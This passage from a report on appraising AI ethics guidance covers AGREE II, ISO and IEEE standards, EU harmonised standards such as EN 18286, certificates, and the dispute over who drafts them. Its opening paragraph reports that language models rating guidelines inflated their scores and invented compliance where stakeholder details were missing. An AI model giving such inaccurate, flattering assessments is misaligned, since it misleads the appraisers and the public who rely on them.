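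The model's scores for clarity were almost exactly right on average, but its scores for stakeholder involvement were 22.3 points too high. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review from October 2026, describes another comparison in which a model's scores for 54 documents about day surgery were 22 to 60 points above the human ones. The review reports that models tended to invent compliance when a document lacked details, particularly about stakeholders. This is a serious fault in appraising ethics guidelines, because one of the main things a reader needs to know is whether anyone consulted the people affected.

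Mao and colleagues also gave their workbook to two AI agents. Agreement with the human consensus rose from 0.613 to 0.709 for the agent based on DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.629 to 0.687 for the one based on o1-mini. Both models are far behind the best models of late 2026, so these results probably understate what a model could do now. But all three studies used clinical guidelines, and better reading skills would not settle what counts as evidence for a moral claim. For now, a model could quote the passage relevant to each item, and people could do the rating. If it found no passage about consultation, the appraisers would know to look for one themselves.

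### Whether a clinical instrument suits ethics

In *Quality of ethical guidelines and ethical content in clinical guidelines*, Strech and Schildmann (2011) set out to show that AGREE could be transferred to ethical guidelines, using guidelines on end-of-life decisions. Much of it does transfer, because people can expect a guideline to state its aims, use clear language, disclose who paid for it and explain when the developers will revise it, whatever their moral views.

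Other AGREE items fit ethics guidelines less well. In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Ethical Guidelines for Online Screening of Mental Health*, South African researchers asked people to appraise an ethics guideline with the AGREE items, but had to adapt them and add a "not applicable" option. Because this would have made domain totals misleading, the researchers reported how many people chose each rating. Shiferaw and colleagues kept the totals by giving every document the same value on two clinical items, so part of each score reflects no judgement of the document.

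The items on evidence are the hardest to transfer. Suppose a guideline recommends that hiring software not penalise career breaks. The recommendation rests on a factual claim, that more women than men take such breaks, and a moral claim, that employers should not hold them against applicants. The guideline's developers can search systematically for studies of the factual claim and judge their quality, but no study can establish the moral claim, which is what the two teams testing the CV product disagreed about.

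For moral claims, it would be better for appraisers to ask for reasons than to mark the evidence items "not applicable", which would leave the most disputed part of the guideline unexamined. Appraisers can check whether the developers stated the moral claim separately from the facts, argued for it, answered the main objections and considered what else the same principle would imply. They can do this without accepting the conclusion, as with the criteria in *MoReBench*.

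A systematic search is useful for finding out which moral questions arise. Mertz and Strech (2014), in *Systematic and transparent inclusion of ethical issues and recommendations*, proposed a six-step method for including ethical issues in clinical guidelines, which the manuals for guideline developers lacked. They acknowledge that the method takes extra money and staff. It also has to be simpler than a philosopher's analysis without leaving the recommendations poorly justified. A list of issues can also be used to find gaps in existing guidelines. When researchers compared national dementia guidelines with a list of 31 ethical issues, the Swiss guideline explicitly addressed 22% of them and the American one 77%, though these percentages do not measure the quality of the advice.

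A guideline can also do well on every domain of AGREE II and still be morally wrong. For example, a group of employers and software vendors writing a guideline for hiring systems could review the literature, survey applicants, disclose their interests, obtain outside review and write clearly, then conclude that software may penalise career breaks as long as applicants know about it. The guideline could score well even if most of the surveyed applicants objected, because AGREE II measures whether the developers sought applicants' views, not whether those views changed anything. Conversely, an eighteenth-century pamphlet that rightly opposed the slave trade would have scored close to zero for rigour.

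Clinical guidelines have this gap too, but researchers can partly close it. *Clinical practice guidelines within the Southern African development community* reported AGREE II scores alongside a separate measure of how well each guideline agreed with the best evidence, so readers could see whether a poorly developed guideline still gave sound advice. Appraisers of ethics guidelines cannot make the same comparison because ethics has no reference that everyone accepts.

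Defenders of AGREE II could reply that in ethics a fair process is more than a means to the right answer. When people disagree about values and have to live under the same rules, a person who lost the argument may accept the result because the process was fair. This is a good reason to score how guidelines are made, particularly those from public bodies. It also means that the instrument has to measure fairness of process well, and three items on stakeholders are not enough for that. An ethics version could extend the existing items like this:

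| Subject | What AGREE II asks | What an ethics version could add |
|---|---|---|
| Affected groups | Did the developers seek the views of the target population? | Which groups cannot avoid the system? Did they have a vote, and what did they change? |
| Reasons | Is there an explicit link between recommendations and evidence? | What moral claim does each recommendation rest on, and how do the developers answer the main objections? |
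| Conflicts | Are the different options clear? | What should users do when two principles conflict, or who decides? |
| Enforcement | Are there criteria for monitoring or auditing? | Who checks, what follows a breach, and how can an affected person complain? |
| Interests | Did the funder influence the content? Did the developers declare competing interests? | Would the developers' own products have to meet the guideline? |

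The first row matters most for hiring software. AGREE II's "target population" was clear when it meant patients, but a developer of hiring guidance could take it to mean the employers who will use the software, and so never speak to an applicant.

The row on enforcement is more debatable. Four of the five ethics documents in the 2023 review by Wang and colleagues already had some criteria for monitoring or auditing, but a criterion has little effect if nobody has the power to apply it. However, a group of philosophers may only want to clarify a principle, and it would be unfair to mark them down for not setting up a complaints office. Appraisers could apply the enforcement questions only to guidelines that claim to govern conduct, including company principles presented as a commitment to the public.

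## How standards bodies appraise ethics guidance and what a certificate shows

Companies can ignore even a well-written ethics guideline, but this becomes harder once a standards body turns its advice into requirements that auditors can check and buyers can write into contracts. ISO and IEC write such standards internationally, and CEN and CENELEC write them for Europe. All four work through national bodies, which appoint experts and vote, while IEEE runs a separate process.

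### How guidance becomes a requirement

An ISO standard starts as a proposal, which the countries on the relevant committee accept or reject. Experts then write a working draft, and the committee's members comment on a committee draft. National bodies comment and vote on the next version, the draft international standard. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating countries are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If only 30 participating countries vote, eight of them can block it. ISO publishes the standard after the final vote, if one is held. The committee later reviews it and may revise or withdraw it.

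These rules favour text that few countries object to. That works well for technical specifications like the size of a bank card, but on moral questions a committee may reach agreement by choosing a vaguer word, such as "appropriate".

Under ISO's drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. If a guideline advises developers to avoid unfair bias, an auditor has no way to check whether they have. A committee might rewrite it as "The developer shall compare the selection rates of men and women before each release and keep the results." The auditor can then ask for the results. But the committee has also made moral choices by including sex and not age, and selection rates and not error rates.

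Standards bodies publish several kinds of document, and buyers can easily confuse them:

| Document | What it contains | Example | What a vendor can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Information without requirements | ISO/IEC TR 24368, on ethical concerns about AI | Only that it has read the report |
| Management-system standard | Requirements for how an organisation sets policies, handles risks and corrects mistakes | ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI | That its organisation works as the standard requires |
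| Product standard | Requirements for a product's properties, often with tests | IEEE 7001, which defines levels of transparency | That this version of the product has those properties |
| European harmonised standard | Technical detail for an EU law, written at the European Commission's request | EN 18286, on quality management under the AI Act | That the authorities should presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers |

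"Harmonised" describes a standard's legal effect, so a harmonised standard can be about an organisation or a product. The effect begins when the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a company that follows the standard has a "presumption of conformity" with the parts of the law that the standard covers. Companies may comply in another way, but they then have to show that their method is good enough.

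### A survey that endorses no values

Standards bodies and researchers have appraised ethics guidance in different ways, the most cautious of which is to describe it without judging it. ISO/IEC TR 24368, published in August 2022, outlines common sources of ethical and societal concern about AI, highlights principles and processes, and maps the relevant standards. According to ISO (2022), the document does not promote any value system.

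This restraint makes sense for a committee of countries with different moral traditions. People who disagree about what is fair can still use the same list of topics. An assessor could also use the list to check whether a guideline has left out a topic, such as the loss of human autonomy.

The list of concerns in ISO/IEC TR 24368 does not help decide whether hiring software may penalise career breaks, since any answer would favour one set of values. The list is not completely neutral either, because somebody had to choose which concerns to include. A vendor that advertises its product as "compliant with ISO/IEC TR 24368" is making an empty claim, because a technical report has no requirements to comply with.

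### Finding what can be standardised

In *Global Challenges in the Standardization of Ethics for Trustworthy AI*, Lewis, Hogan and colleagues (2020) looked for parts of existing guidance that international standards could build on. They compared IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, the guidelines of the EU expert group that later wrote ALTAI, and the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI.

Lewis and colleagues sorted the statements in each document by how strongly they were worded. They counted "must" as a requirement, "should" as a recommendation, and "can" or "may" as a permission. They put statements that seemed to tell people what to do without using these words in a separate group.

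The wording varied even within the IEEE and EU documents, perhaps because many people wrote them. The coders therefore had to make fine distinctions, for example counting "critical" in the EU guidelines as a requirement but "important" in the IEEE document as a recommendation. The three documents also had different purposes. The OECD was addressing governments, while IEEE was writing largely for engineers, so a document with more requirements is not necessarily stricter about the same things.

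Lewis and colleagues also warn that agreement on principles can hide disagreement about values. The EU guidelines focus on individual rights and do not mention the right of solidarity, which covers collective action at work. IEEE acknowledges that its principles may lean towards Western ethics. Confucian thought and the African tradition of Ubuntu give more weight to community and relationships, which could change how people balance one person's privacy against a benefit to many. Lewis and colleagues expect such differences to limit any standard that depends on agreement about values.

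They propose starting with the roles people play in making and using AI, and the points where one party must communicate with another. For the CV product, a standard could specify what the vendor must tell employers about its tests, and what employers must tell applicants. Countries that disagree about career breaks might still agree that a vendor should disclose whether its product penalises them. Disclosure would give people the information to challenge the penalty, but it would not protect applicants from it.

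### Testing IEEE documents against a draft law

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied which existing documents could help companies comply with the AI Act. In *AI Watch*, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) assessed eight IEEE documents, most of them unfinished or unpublished at the time, against what was then a draft of the law. The law places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants.

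The reviewers asked how well each document covered AI, whether it applied across sectors, and whether it was mature and detailed enough to use. They also considered how easily a company could show that it complied, what was missing, and whether the document filled a gap in existing standards. They rated these points green, orange or red.

Then they scored how well the document covered individual articles of the law, from 0 to 1. The score is roughly breadth multiplied by depth. A document that covered three-quarters of an article at three-quarters of the ideal depth would get 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, so a useful document can get a middling score.

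| IEEE document | Best coverage | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 7000, ethical concerns in design | Risk management 0.56 | Mostly covers early design; does not set the values |
| 7001 (draft), transparency | Record keeping 0.75 | Some vague terms; little on how people can intervene |
| 7003 (draft), algorithmic bias | Data 0.60, risk management 0.56 | Unfinished; needs more on metrics, thresholds and justified bias |
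| 7010, human well-being | Risk management 0.38 | Suits large-scale trends better than single products |
| 2841 (draft), deep learning | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity 0.50 | Little technical detail; overlaps with ISO/IEC work |
| Certification criteria, accountability | Human oversight 0.56 | About half the criteria irrelevant, repetitive or abstract |
| Certification criteria, transparency | Transparency, records and oversight, each 0.38 | Partly out of date; little guidance on scoring |
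| Certification criteria, bias | Risk and quality management, each 0.38 | Little on training data or how to measure bias |

Soler Garrido and colleagues considered standards 7000, 7001 and 7003 highly valuable. They rated 7003, the bias standard, more highly than its scores suggest, because bias affects most of the law's requirements but has no article of its own.

IEEE 7000 describes how a design team can consult the people concerned, identify and rank the values at stake, and turn them into requirements for the product. A team designing the CV product might hear from applicants who worry about career breaks, require that breaks not lower an applicant's rank, and test for this. The standard gives priority to legal requirements but otherwise accepts different sets of values. A team could follow every step and still choose values that do not match the risks the law is meant to address.

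IEEE 7001 sets out levels of transparency. Lower levels require documents and training material, and higher levels require explanations of the system's decisions. In 2023, reviewers doubted that methods for producing these explanations were reliable enough to standardise, since an explanation may not reflect how the system reached its decision.

The reviewers wanted the draft of IEEE 7003 to give more detail on how to distinguish justified from unjustified bias. The two teams that disagreed about career breaks could not resolve this same question.

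Two experts reviewed each document separately and then agreed on a joint result. The appraisal gives only the joint results, so readers cannot tell how much the experts initially disagreed. The scores also apply to the versions available between 2019 and 2022.

The Joint Research Centre assessed whether the finished text would help a company comply with a particular law, whereas AGREE II mainly assesses how the developers worked. The Centre took its values from the law and did not ask whether they were right. That is reasonable for a body advising legislators and standards committees, but it means a high score is evidence that a text is legally useful, not that it is morally good.

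### The slow arrival of European standards

In May 2023 the Commission formally asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the AI Act. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. That month, Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan*, found that the international standards under consideration only partly met the law's requirements, and that European standards were already planned to fill many of the gaps.

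After the EU adopted the law, the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* described what these standards should do. They should address risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI. The harmonised standards should focus on the product, from first design to everyday use, and apply across sectors. They should also work for current techniques, including products built on general-purpose models, and be consistent with one another.

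Standards also need clear requirements, because a document that contains only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. The Joint Research Centre wants standards to define how providers should choose their measures and thresholds and what evidence they need to justify them, but it does not expect one standard to set the right accuracy threshold for every system.

Drafting the standards has taken longer than planned. The Joint Research Centre reported that the experts often struggled to agree on what new standards should cover. European Commission officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. A year later, the Commission said it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It was not then planning to write its own "common specifications", although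 the law allows it to.

EN 18286 was the first of the standards to appear. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the EU AI Act requires of providers. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), dates from October 2025, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the finished version at the end of July 2026. The standard gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, when the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, 2026).

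Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the requirements themselves, which were due to start applying in August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the rules for certain high-risk systems will now apply from December 2027, and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products from August 2028. The delay gives the committees more time, but people affected by these systems must wait longer for the law's protection.

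EN 18286 gives the CV product's vendor a recognised way to organise its quality management. The vendor still has to show that the product itself meets the law's requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight.

### What two certificates attest

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI in an organisation. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct failures. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing those effects. Certificates come from separate certification bodies, not from ISO. These bodies send auditors to inspect records and interview staff, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for them, such as the competence of their auditors.

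The certificate means that auditors found the organisation's management system met the standard when they examined it, within a stated scope that may be one office or one product line. The auditors check a sample of the organisation's work. The standard sets no minimum level of fairness for the organisation's products.

BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the AI Act. The law requires providers to have procedures for designing and testing each system, reporting serious incidents and communicating with the authorities. ISO/IEC 42001 covers design and testing through the organisation's overall processes and lets the organisation select the controls it needs. BSI found no equivalent requirements in the standard for reporting incidents or communicating with authorities. BSI sells standards and certification, so it benefits when companies decide they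 need another standard.

The Commission had independently concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting Article 17, because the two have different aims and understand "risk" differently. For example, a vendor worried about risks to its own business might treat a biased ranking as a risk of lawsuits and bad publicity. The law requires it to consider the applicant who loses an interview, even if that applicant never finds out or complains.

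IEEE's CertifAIEd scheme assesses a product, service or system against ethical criteria. The Joint Research Centre reviewed the scheme's 2019 criteria, which list "drivers" that support a value and "inhibitors" that undermine it. Human oversight is a driver of accountability, and "rubber stamping" is an inhibitor. A recruiter who approved every rejection without reading the application would be rubber stamping. Protecting trade secrets is an inhibitor of transparency.

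An assessment under the scheme starts with an analysis of the product's likely harms and benefits. This analysis determines which sets of criteria apply. The developer's evidence goes into a document called a "Case for Ethics". Assessors decide whether the product passes and can also recommend improvements.

The 2019 criteria, which included "adequate" measures and "desirable performance", relied heavily on the assessors' judgement. Soler Garrido and colleagues found the scale for accountability evidence subjective. They expected IEEE's newer procedure to solve some of these problems but had not reviewed it in full.

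A buyer can learn more about the ethics of a particular product from a CertifAIEd certificate, but an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is probably easier for another auditor to confirm. Auditors can more easily agree on whether a company keeps records of its risk assessments than on whether its product has an acceptable level of bias.

### A certified vendor and an unfair product

Suppose the CV product's vendor holds both certificates when it releases the update that marks applicants down for career breaks. Whether either certificate would have warned a buyer depends on how the fault arose:

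| How the fault arose | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | CertifAIEd assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor followed its test procedure, which covered sex and ethnicity, and nobody thought of career breaks | It would probably remain valid if the vendor corrects the fault | The assessors would find the fault only if they or the people they consulted thought of career breaks |
| The vendor found the penalty, decided that employers would accept it, and recorded its reasons | It might remain valid, because the vendor sets its own criteria for acceptable risk | Assessors who read the records would find the penalty, but might disagree about whether it is justified |
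| The vendor skipped its own tests to release the update sooner | Auditors should require a correction if the update is in their sample | An assessment of the earlier version would miss the fault |

In the first two cases, the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can be accurate even though the product is unfair, because it covers the vendor's management rather than its software. A vendor that prints "certified ethical AI" beside the ISO number encourages people to mistake the certificate for proof of a fair product.

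A certified vendor should have test records, a person responsible for the product and a procedure for correcting faults, so an applicant's complaint is more likely to reach someone who can investigate it. Certified vendors may also release fewer unfair products, but a certificate alone is not evidence that they do.

Following EN 18286 would not guarantee fairness either. The authorities could presume that the vendor's quality management meets Article 17 and still find that the product breaks another part of the law. But Article 17 requires the vendor to monitor products after release and report serious incidents, so the vendor might discover the fault sooner.

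An accurate advertisement would be less impressive: "Our Berlin office holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management of AI development. The certificate does not cover the fairness of version 2.2." A buyer who read this would know to ask for the fairness test results.

### The dispute over who writes the rules

Harmonised standards have legal effect, but committees of unelected experts write them, and the public does not learn whom those experts work for. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, an organisation that monitors corporate lobbying, complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

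The complaint relied on two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice. In 2016 the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in access to them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the process should also be open while experts are writing the standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and do more to balance the interests represented. It said a few large companies dominated the AI committee.

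In February 2026, the Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect, so the public interest that the court recognised does not yet apply. It added that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also defended industry's large role, saying that companies have much of the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

The argument about drafts may be a correct reading of the court's ruling, but it is a weak defence of secrecy. By the time a standard gains legal effect, the experts have already made the choices an outsider might want to question. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, the European Ombudsman points out that the court had not decided whether the public interest also extends to minutes and lists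 of participants.

On the charge that corporations dominate the committee, the Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. That does not settle the matter. The Commission did not say how many experts had answered, and the results are on an internal platform. "Independents" may include consultants with corporate clients. A large company can also gain influence beyond its number of experts by paying someone to attend every meeting for years. However, the lack of public information also makes the charge hard to prove.

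Small companies, trade unions and consumers are also represented. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for EN 18286 and the planned standard on risk management. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU funds these organisations, but the trade unions' operating grant, which averages €366,000 a year, has to cover their work on standards in all subjects. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such groups to contribute.

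The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that she found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more transparency. The decision does not settle whether technical committees should make moral choices.

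### Moral choices and technical committees

Critics can object to the experts' task without doubting their honesty. How much unfairness to allow in a hiring product, and which applicants should bear it, are moral and political questions, and engineering skill gives nobody a special right to answer them for everyone else. Publishing the minutes would show which experts decided these questions, but would not give them a mandate to do so.

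The Commission responds that legislators set the essential requirements and committees add the technical detail. Anyone with an interest can comment on a draft during a public enquiry. Commission officials then check the standard against the law, and the European Parliament or a national government can formally object to it even after publication in the Official Journal.

This division of labour is hard to maintain when the subject is fairness. The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards calls for reproducible tests, wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, and no interpretation of legal requirements. A committee writing a test for discrimination in hiring can hardly satisfy all three. To make the test reproducible, the committee has to specify whether an unbroken work record counts as a qualification, and that choice partly determines what the test treats as discrimination.

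Supporters of standards reply, like defenders of benchmarks, that somebody will make the choice anyway. Without a standard, each assessor decides alone how strict to be. The consultant who tested the CV product on 40 old applications could call it fair, another assessor could demand much more testing, and a vendor could hire the more lenient one. An applicant has little influence over a private contract between a vendor and a consultant. A published standard at least applies the same rule to competing products, and people can campaign to change it.

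This is a good argument for common rules, but not for letting technical committees decide everything in them. Legislators or an equality regulator could decide whether employers may count career breaks against applicants. The committee could then specify how many applications to test, how to match them and how to report uncertainty. The experts would still make some moral choices, such as which groups are large enough to test separately, but fewer and less important ones.

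Public authorities cannot settle every such question in advance for every product. If a standard leaves one open, as the Joint Research Centre expects for many thresholds, the vendor will decide. The committee could require the vendor to publish and explain its choice. An applicant with a career break could at least find out that the vendor had chosen to count it against them.
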